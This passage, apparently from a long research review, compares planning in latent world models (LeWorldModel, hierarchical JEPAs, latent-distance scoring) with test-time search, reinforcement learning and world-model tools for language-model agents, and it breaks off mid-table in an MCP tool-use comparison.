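LeCun proposes that agents predict in latent space, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA for control has an encoder and a predictor. During training, the encoder converts two consecutive images into short lists of numbers, one for each image. The predictor then predicts the second list from the first list and the action, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted list and the real one. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, it can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as flickering lights in a warehouse.

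This objective has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every image the same description, so the predictor is always right but the model is useless. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun and colleagues published in 2026, avoids this by also training the encoder to spread its descriptions out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours.

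The agent receives its task as an image of the goal. The planner encodes this image and the current one, then searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 sequences of five action blocks, rolls each one forward in the model, and scores it by the squared distance between the final predicted description and the goal's. It keeps the best 30, samples 300 new sequences resembling them, and repeats this for 30 rounds in total. One plan therefore requires 9,000 sequences and 45,000 predictions. Each block covers five steps in the environment, so the planner looks 25 steps ahead.

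Planning like this would be much slower with a model that generates images. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from Meta, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels.

The planner has no learned value function. It scores a sequence only by how closely the outcome resembles the goal in latent space, so the score depends on the encoder, which wasn't trained to evaluate plans. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the basic score averages over 256 image patches, so a patch of bare table counts as much as the patch showing the object to be moved.

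### Replacing the search with a small network

Once researchers have trained a model like this, they can freeze it and change only how the agent uses it. Many of the 2026 experiments do this on four simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, the agent moves between two rooms joined by a door. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Reacher, it moves a jointed arm to a target pose. In Cube, it uses a robot arm to pick up and move a cube. Usually the goal is a frame from 25 steps later in a recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it.

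Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, replaced LeWorldModel's search with a network of 1.5 million parameters. The network takes the descriptions of the current state and the goal, and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. To train it, they picked a moment in a recorded demonstration, treated a later frame as the goal, and taught the network to output the action the demonstrator took. Training takes about 20 minutes per task.

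Two other methods still use the model to some extent during planning. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to generate several paths through latent space from the start to the goal. A second network converts the paths into actions, and the agent simulates these in the frozen model to choose the best. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that proposes a plan, receives the model's prediction of where the plan leads, and revises it three times.

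| Task | Random actions | Search | Small network | Generated paths | Revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 2% | 83% | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| Reacher | 10% | 70% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Cube | 48% | 67% | 99% | 100% | 92% |

Each group ran its own evaluations, so small differences between the last three columns mean little. The reductions in computation are large, however. Nguyen's network decides 100 to 130 times faster than the search, and LePlanner makes 20 predictions per plan instead of 45,000.

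A bigger search budget doesn't close the gap on most of these tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tried 12 settings, from 60 to 30,000 sequences per plan. The best setting reached 86% on TwoRoom, 76% on Reacher and 68% on Cube. On Push-T, the best setting beat the small network with 90%, but took 35 times as long.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that LeWorldModel's latent space is organised well enough for learned inference to replace search. But the small network copies demonstrators, so its success could also come from whatever planning they did. Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, tested a policy that imitates demonstrations without a world model. At the usual distance, it reached most goals on three of the four tasks (all of them on TwoRoom, 90% on Cube and 74% on Push-T) but none on Reacher.

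LePlanner is better evidence that the model itself helps, because it never copies a recorded action. It learns by trying plans in the frozen model, with a penalty for actions unlike any in the recordings. But it still compares a plan with its predicted outcome before acting, which is a very small amount of planning, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without planning.

The small network also encodes a new image after every step, whereas the search planner carries out all 25 steps of a plan before encoding another. On TwoRoom, the network accounts for only 20% of the variation in the demonstrators' actions, but it still reaches every goal because it only has to move in roughly the right direction and correct its course along the way.

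Replanning more often can make the search planner less successful. When Bansal and colleagues made it replan after every block on Push-T, its success rate fell from 90% to 34%. A problem they describe may explain the drop. If a plan aims to reach the goal at the end of its horizon, each replan sets a new deadline, so the agent can keep approaching the goal without reaching it. They trained LePlanner to avoid this by reaching the goal as early as the recorded episode did and then staying there.

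An early failure by Nguyen's team also suggests that the latent space is less orderly than the team's later success implies. They drew a straight line in latent space from the start to the goal and used a network to infer the action for each segment. The network inferred actions almost perfectly on real transitions, but the agent planned poorly. The difficulty was finding a path the agent could follow, which is the part of the problem that search is supposed to solve.

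All these methods do worse when the goal is farther away. On Push-T, the small network's success falls from 94% for goals five steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. Du and colleagues trained a similar network together with its world model and tested it on goals up to 75 steps away. It reached 80% of Push-T goals at 25 steps and 42% at 75, while LeWorldModel with search reached 88% and 12%. Search did better at the shorter distance and much worse at the longer one, the opposite of what one would expect if the search planner's strength were looking ahead.

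### When moving away from the goal improves the score

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced the cause of a similar collapse in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where the search planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Accumulated model error does not seem to explain the drop. When Singh rolled the model forward along recorded episodes, its error after 75 steps was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never searched more than 25 steps ahead.

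Singh then compared the distance between pairs of positions in the rooms with the distance between their descriptions in latent space.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance is a useful guide only near the goal. Beyond 80 units it is almost flat, and beyond about 120 it falls. An agent 110 units from its goal can therefore improve its score by moving to a point 200 units away. Something like this happened in 26 of the 37 failures, where the agent ended up further from the goal than it started.

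The encoder had preserved the agent's position, which a simple linear probe recovered almost perfectly from the same descriptions. When Singh scored plans by the distance between positions decoded by the probe, and changed nothing else, success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 88%.

A second remedy worked even better. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two frames from a recorded episode were, and used this estimate as the score. The planner then reached 98% of the goals 100 steps away, the same share as at 25 steps. The network estimates physical distance less accurately than the probe, but it accounts for the wall. Its estimate is about 24% greater for points in different rooms than for points equally far apart in the same room, whereas the original latent distance is about 4% smaller.

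If an agent loses one point per step, its value function estimates the number of steps remaining. Singh therefore improved the value function and left the encoder, dynamics model and search unchanged. The planner still looked only 25 steps ahead but reached goals 100 steps away. The error bounds imply that a better value function can replace deeper planning, and here it did so almost completely.

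The second remedy, the learned step count, depends on accurate predictions. With the officially released LeWorldModel weights, planning reached 14% of the distant goals. Scoring by decoded position raised this to 70%, but the learned step count raised it only to 34%, after Singh had also trained the step-counting network on imagined states. The model predicts less accurately with those weights, and the step-counting network is unreliable on imagined states that differ from real ones.

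Singh also compared four versions of the model. The more closely latent distance followed true distance, the more of the distant goals the planner reached. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions did best, reaching 80% of them. The paper's figures contradict its claim that success ran in exactly the opposite order to prediction accuracy, because the version that reached 14% predicted less accurately than the one that reached 26%. These results come from one environment, with one training run per version and 50 goals per test.

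The diagnosis seems to hold more widely. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) links recorded states to their nearest neighbours in latent space and scores plans by the shortest route through the resulting network. With LeWorldModel unchanged, success on the most distant goals rose from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% in Reacher, and it also rose on the other two tasks. Finding the shortest route is still a form of search, though it takes little computation.

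More accurate prediction can't fix a planner that uses a bad score to rank its plans. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator on sixteen robot-arm tasks, and planning still failed when the target lay beyond the planner's five-step horizon. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction error is a poor guide to which models will plan well, and that a better guide is how easily an action can be inferred from the change it causes in latent space. A model could predict the scenery accurately but fail to distinguish clearly between the effects of different actions, which a planner needs to compare.

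### Two levels of planning

Besides a better score, intermediate goals can also help a planner reach distant goals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second dynamics model that predicts much further ahead in a single step. This model takes macro-actions, short codes that each represent a sequence of ordinary actions. An upper planner uses it to search for a series of macro-actions that leads to the goal. The first predicted state in that series becomes a subgoal, and a lower planner searches for the ordinary actions that reach it.

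Planning at two levels makes the search much smaller. For Push-T goals 75 steps away, a single-level planner has to choose 150 numbers at once, in 15 blocks of ten. With two levels, the upper planner chooses five macro-actions and the lower one chooses 50 numbers.

| Planner for Push-T | Parameters | 50 steps away | 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 44 million | 55% | 17% |
| One level, larger model | 98 million | 35% | 15% |
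| Two levels | 94 million | 78% | 61% |

The larger single-level model did no better on the distant goals and considerably worse on the nearer ones, so size doesn't explain the improvement. The upper level changes prediction as well as planning, because it has its own dynamics model. On real robot recordings, a single long-range prediction was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds than a chain of short ones. The improvement therefore comes from both easier search and better prediction.

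A test on a real robot arm separates the two more cleanly. The arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere, given only a picture of the result. It first had to reach for the object, which could take it further from the final picture. The single-level planner never succeeded in 50 trials with either object. The two-level planner succeeded 70% of the time with the cup and 60% with the box. The researchers then gave the single-level planner an extra picture of the moment of grasping, and it succeeded 80% of the time with both objects, using the same world model and the same kind of search.

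So the model already predicted the consequences of actions well enough, and the agent failed because it couldn't find a useful intermediate goal. A person supplied that goal in the test. Intermediate goals weren't enough on their own, since Octo, a robot policy trained on demonstrations, received the same extra pictures and succeeded only 20% and 10% of the time.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, goes further by giving each level its own latent space. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below, and training discourages it from keeping information it can't predict over that interval. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the higher levels keep the robot's position but lose much of the detail about its legs. Using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning.

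To check how much of this came from a better measure of distance to the goal, the researchers planned with only the bottom level of the three-level model but measured that distance in the higher latent spaces. The best result was 22%. Planning at three time scales within a single latent space reached a little over half of the full system's 73%. Neither change alone did nearly as well as both together, so most of the gain can't be credited to the representation or the planner separately.

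The benefits also depend on the task. Scoring in the higher latent spaces gave no clear advantage on Push-T or Cube, where the fast and slow parts of the scene are less distinct. The three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because many of the recorded episodes are too short to train the upper levels, which left it with only 58% of the usual training data.

*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) amortised the planning in these layered models. The original planner gradually refines its action sequences, which takes up to 97.7% of the running time. Li's team trained networks to propose 16 or 32 plans per level and used the frozen models to choose among them. This method ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the longer tasks and raised the success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

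One of their comparisons shows that a stronger search may not improve results. On Push-T, the original planner found plans with a predicted cost of 16.9, against 73.7 for the proposed plans, but it reached the goal in 42% of episodes, compared with 48% for the proposed plans. Its actions were also much less like those in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues suspect that a planner that optimises hard ends up exploiting errors in the model, much as breadth-first search in MuZero chose actions that the value function overrated.

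### Straighter paths through latent space

If the shape of the latent space misleads planners, researchers can try to change it during training. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, trained LeWorldModel with an added penalty for sharp turns. If v₁ and v₂ are the changes in the description over two successive steps, the penalty is

1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

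The penalty is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The researchers varied its weight and kept the planner the same.

| Weight of the penalty | TwoRoom | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| 0.005 | 91% | 93% | 88% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 55% | 81% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 21% | 84% | 87% |

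This is one of the few tests that change the representation and the dynamics but keep the search the same. Straightening helps planning greatly in TwoRoom and Cube, and slightly in Reacher when its weight is low, but it ruins planning in Push-T when its weight is high.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by the distances between the predicted outcomes of different plans. Suppose the warehouse robot compares two routes, one of which ends a metre closer to the loading bay. The predicted end states also differ in ways unrelated to the bay, such as which shelves are in view, and these differences add noise to the score. Straightening shrinks all the differences but tends to preserve more of the difference in the direction of the goal, so the better route stands out. Too much straightening makes that difference too small for the planner to detect. On Push-T, the heavily penalised encoder also paid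 less attention to the block and the pusher, and more to the middle of the image.

No single setting was best for all four tasks. An agent that has to cope with unfamiliar tasks can't choose the weight for each one after testing, the way an engineer can. The loss on Push-T was also far larger than any of the gains.

### How much a good representation makes easy

A representation makes planning easy if distances in it match the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. An agent can then reach a distant goal by repeatedly choosing an action that brings it closer. But such a representation would contain a value function for every possible goal, so learning it would require solving a very large number of planning problems in advance.

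LeWorldModel's training doesn't require this. It rewards descriptions that are predictable and well spread out, and Singh's results show that such descriptions can contain everything the planner needs in a form it can't use. These experiments therefore support the weak form of the claim mainly under the broad definition, which counts evaluation as part of the world model. Under the strict definition, the most telling cases count against it, because an adequate encoder and dynamics model failed until someone supplied a better score or a subgoal.

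The tests are also easier than they look. Random actions solve almost half of the Cube episodes. Goals come from recorded episodes, so the agent always starts on a route that a demonstrator completed in a few dozen steps. *ATLAS* (2026) ranked test episodes by how far the demonstrator's route lay from the training data. For TwoRoom goals 50 steps away, LeWorldModel with search succeeded in 75% of the more familiar half and 41% of the less familiar half. On Push-T the figures were 48% and 42%. Some of the less familiar routes may have been harder for other reasons. *AnyGoal* (2026) changes the goal instead. It describes a model that had learned Push-T but did badly when the task was to avoid the block, even though this takes only ordinary movement around a familiar scene.

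The simulated tasks also have a fixed camera and an unchanging background, which hides a serious problem with encoding. When Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects vary, the encoder represented the scenery but not the robot. Scenery is easy to predict, so the training objective favoured encoding it, and the resulting plans were worthless. Adding a second objective, predicting each action from the states before and after it, solved this. Planning at two levels then worked better than planning at one, but the researchers only compared the plans with the recorded movements and did not test them on a robot.

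Nguyen and colleagues say that irreversible mistakes and longer chains of physical contact still need to be tested. Choosing whatever looks closest to the goal should fail most often under these conditions. For example, an agent that pushes a block into a corner can't correct the mistake by looking again.

At least one paper directly compares planning with learned policies in unfamiliar surroundings. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* trained agents on 25 mazes and tested them on 20 new ones. On the longest routes, the best of three policies that don't plan with a model reached 48% of goals. A single-level planner reached 44% (and 63% in a separate comparison), while a two-level planner reached 83%. On medium routes, even the single-level planner beat the best policy, by 84% to 73%. The planners could work out new routes from what they had learned about movement and walls, whereas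 the policies had to rely on choices learned in other mazes.

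## Language models: longer deliberation against better knowledge of the environment

The planners in those mazes ran a separate dynamics model, so researchers could see when they planned and how far ahead they looked. Any planning is harder to observe in a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because a single network describes the situation, makes the predictions and judges them. Developers can get better answers by letting the model use more computation per answer, and the usual methods for doing this resemble planning to different degrees.

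### What counts as planning in text

A language model can reason in writing before it answers. This reasoning is planning only where it compares possible courses of action. Suppose a language model directs the warehouse robot. It is planning when it compares a route through aisle one with a route through aisle three. Writing that aisle two is blocked is encoding, because it improves the model's description of the current state.

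With repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times, and a vote or a checker picks one of the answers. This fits the definition of planning because it compares complete solutions before committing to one, but extra samples increase the search budget without increasing the depth. Tree search comes closest to what game programs do. The model proposes several next steps, a judge scores the partial solutions, and a program extends the highest-scoring ones.

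Even tree search with a language model only loosely resembles game search. When a model adds a line to a proof, the next state is just the old text plus the new line, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The only hard parts are proposing a useful line and judging whether it is right. Depth also has no fixed unit, because a step can be a token, a line or a whole argument. Prediction becomes difficult only when the model acts on something outside its own text, such as a website or a robot.

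Written look-ahead may also have no effect on what the model does. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden's team had used with people. They analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, using another language model to list the moves each text considered. On average, the models' deepest lines ran from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but depth made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of candidates.

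The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from the moves it had written about. For every language model, a rule that scored only the positions right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that worked back from the ends of the lines. They also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three of the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they restored only the passages on the move's immediate consequences, the decision changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns, and restoring the deeper passages too made almost no difference.

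Deliberation helps these models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. But the models seem to benefit from considering more options, not from looking further ahead. However, the one-step rule counts the opponent's open threats, so it partly accounts for the opponent's reply. The network may also look ahead internally without writing it down, as Leela's does in chess. The fitted depth of four to six moves for people came from a method that tends to overstate depth, so the contrast with people is less certain than the results about the models themselves.

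### More computation per answer

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did much to start the current interest in computation at answer time. It compared a small model that used extra computation on each answer with a model 14 times larger, keeping total computation equal. The small model could perform better, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. Adjusting the method to the difficulty of each problem made the extra computation more than four times as efficient as best-of-N, which samples a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

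Extra attempts help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed, which is why the small model needs some initial success and why random search failed on the long chain with dead ends. With 256 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. At 0.1% the chance is 23%, and at zero no number of attempts helps. *VerifiAgent* (2025) summarises research by Brown and colleagues, which found that across many problems of varying difficulty, the share solved at least once grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

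In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The small model used a process reward model, a separately trained network that scores each step of a solution, so its success came from both more search and better evaluation. The best search method depended on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

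Longer written reasoning brings similar gains. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied how many tokens two models with 32 billion parameters could use on 60 problems from a mathematics competition.

| Tokens allowed | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Each doubling of the number of tokens adds between 5 and 9 points, much like the steady gains from doubling the search in board games. Each extra token still adds less than the one before, and the paper stresses these diminishing returns. However, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levels off early on easy benchmarks and much later on hard ones, and concluded that more computation can't solve problems that are too hard for the model.

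*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of reasoning, found that how much models gain from more thinking depends on the task. Raising the thinking level from low to medium helped spatial tasks most, by 0.42 on the benchmark's ability scale. Raising it from medium to high added 0.26 in logical reasoning but only 0.12 to 0.13 in spatial tasks and in tasks that depend on knowledge of the world. We would expect this if deliberation can work out what follows from known facts but can't supply missing ones.

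In Hex, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search, but researchers have not found a similarly stable ratio for language models. With longer deliberation, a small model can match one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model sometimes gets right.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds new abilities or makes it easier to draw out those already in the base model (the model before RLVR).

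In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

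The researchers read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. Of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that a base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

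If they are right, RLVR is a form of amortised planning, because it teaches the model to produce in one attempt what it could otherwise have found with many attempts and a perfect checker. The amortisation is also far from complete, since for six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that training produces real gains that the overall pass@256 score doesn't show. Tracking individual problems showed that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable as training continued, so the total fell. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

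Standard training makes such gains rare, for a reason that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain. A common algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times, and weights each attempt by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight 99% of the time.

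Cai's team had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained the model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This method gets past the limit, but the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the new solutions came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

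The most recent evidence favours the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of the final outputs but didn't reshape the models' internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a middle position in which reinforcement learning mainly helps the model choose among solutions it can already find, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies the possibility that some of this new behaviour consists of combining old skills. The middle position seems right, although most of these experiments used small open models and short training. Yue's team also points out that its models answered in a single turn, without interacting with an environment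 that could show them something new.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities easier to reach, what a model learned from its original data limits its abilities, and search can only approach that limit. This would support the claim that world models matter more than planning depth, under the broad definition of a world model. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, search can create knowledge by trying things and checking them, as it did for AlphaZero, and it matters more for training than its effect on single answers suggests. Neither possibility has much bearing on the claim under the strict definition, because solving a mathematics problem on paper hardly requires a dynamics model.

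### How accurate the judge must be

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which attempt that is. Tree search depends even more on judging solutions correctly, because it has to choose which partial ones to extend. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate these judgements have to be. A language model wrote database queries or short programs for mathematics problems, a judge scored them, and one of three methods used the scores. Re-ranking picks the best of several complete programs, iterative correction repeatedly revises a program, and tree search builds one a piece at a time.

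The researchers first simulated judges by comparing each program's output with the correct answer and randomly reversing the score with a set probability. With judges that were at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to outperform them. Tree search relies on the judge repeatedly, while re-ranking relies on it only once, and a simplified calculation suggests why this requires such high accuracy. If a program takes five steps and the judge independently favours a good continuation 80% of the time, all five choices are good in only a third of cases. This rises to 59% of cases with a 90% accurate judge and 90% with a 98% accurate one.

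Real judges fell short of the threshold on most tasks. On a hard set of database questions, GPT-4-Turbo could tell a correct query from an incorrect one 76% of the time, and the smaller CodeLlama-13B did no better than chance. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's mistakes, it preferred a query that would not run. The researchers therefore ran each program and gave the judge the result. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly on an easier set, where the model got 62.3% without search.

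| Judge | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, reading the program | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same model, also shown the result of running it | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.2% |

The generator and search methods are the same in every row. With a poor judge, more elaborate search made the answers worse, and tree search was worth using only with the perfect judge. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Better evaluation made search more useful instead of reducing the need for it, as with MR.Q's ten value functions.

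The improvement in the middle row came from better information about consequences. Running a program shows exactly what an action does, so the computer served as a perfect dynamics model for that step and made the judge more accurate. This is some of the best evidence from language models for the claim under the strict definition, even though the agent learned nothing about its environment and only tried the action where it could do no harm.

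These models date from 2023, and later ones judge much better, but imperfect checkers limit any model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a model that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose 20% of its programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass anyway. The first program to pass will then be correct 80% of the time, however many attempts the model has. For a weaker model with 5% correct and 5% wrong but passing, the figure is 50%. In the paper's experiments, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no amount of resampling would let them match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

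The ceiling on what a model gains by sampling more answers depends on how they are checked. It disappears when the check is exact, as when a computer verifies a proof, and it can rise when the model spends more effort on checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a model sampled many answers and checked them itself, and its accuracy kept improving well past the point where majority voting stopped helping.

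Once an agent can check solutions well, its performance can be limited by the range of solutions it proposes. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which a program can test each proposed rule on worked examples. Generating more varied rules helped this system more than choosing among them more carefully. This result is consistent with the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cautions that the benefit of extra computation depends on the task and on the method of search and checking.

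### Agents that can consult a world model

If language models do badly because they mispredict what their actions will do, a better predictor should help. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that process both images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding an object in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each step, the agent could act for real or try the action in an exact copy of the environment, which served as a world model that made no errors.

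| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Share of episodes in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |

Of the nine models, six did worse with access to the copy, two did slightly better and one did the same. Forcing the agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance in every task. The agents often got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without acting, or misread the simulation's results. On questions about images, where a video generator served as the world model, most models almost never used it, and GPT-5 never did.

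GPT-5 did benefit from simulation in the tasks where looking ahead is most obviously useful, with success rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Across the models as a whole, more frequent simulation was associated with lower success, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, because agents may simulate more when already stuck. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation also uses one of a limited number of turns, which could explain some of the lower success.

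The agents resemble the earlier extreme case of a perfect simulator with no evaluation. They could find out what any action would do, but they had no guidance on which actions to try or how good the results were. An ordinary search program given the same copy of the environment should have little trouble with a small frozen lake, because it can try every route. The experiment therefore shows that prediction alone is not enough, but it gives little evidence of how well an agent could do with perfect prediction and a competent planner.

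*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system in which the agent drafts an action, a language model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent can then revise the action. The predictor keeps a record of what earlier actions led to and writes rules for itself when its predictions turn out wrong. In the full version, the agent sees a prediction only if the predictor gave it a high enough probability.

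WorldEvolver made predictions much more accurate. In ScienceWorld, a text game set in a laboratory, Gemma-4-26B predicted the exact next observation 0.4% of the time on its own and 52% of the time with WorldEvolver. The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. Each agent had five tries at each task, and the task counted as completed if any try succeeded.

| Agent and environment | No world model | WorldEvolver, all predictions shown | WorldEvolver, only confident predictions shown |
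|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |

These figures are for a style of agent called ReflAct, and a second style gave similarly mixed results. ScienceWorld has 90 tasks, so the rise from 60.0% to 62.2% amounts to two tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini, the margins of error with and without a world model overlapped in every setting. Two competing world models lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, at worst from 50% to 31%. One of them predicted considerably better than the unaided language model, so better prediction can still leave an agent worse off if it comes to rely on predictions that are mostly wrong.

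Clearing WorldEvolver's memory gave a similar result. Erasing it before each new episode cut exact predictions in ScienceWorld from 52% to 21%. Erasing it before each new task, but keeping it between tries at the same task, lowered success by only about one point. The agent sees what happens after every action, so it can recover from most bad forecasts. This might not hold in tasks where mistakes are irreversible.

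In these experiments, the same language model served as both agent and predictor, so its predictions could repeat information the agent already had, such as that a locked door wouldn't open. The agent also considered one action at a time and looked only one step ahead. WorldEvolver therefore tests the value of prediction with almost no planning, and its small gains don't show how much the same predictions could improve a deeper search.

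### A stronger planner in place of a world model

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) ask whether a stronger planner can make up for having no world model. Their agents answered requests using online tools, such as search services and databases, connected through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each of the 24 tasks needed tools from two or three services. The baseline agent called a real tool, read the result and decided what to do next. Agents with a world model used a language model to simulate the tools' replies, settled on a plan and carried it out without revising it.

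The planners were two language models, GPT-OSS-120B and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, the versions with a world model choose plans by Monte Carlo tree search, with GPT-OSS-120B simulating the tools. The overall score averages ratings for completing the task, choosing the right tools and ordering the steps well.

| Planner | World model | Overall score | Fulfilment of the request | Real tool calls per task |
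|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 36.1 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 44.8 | 32.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 56.6 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 38.7 | 46.1 | 1.9 |

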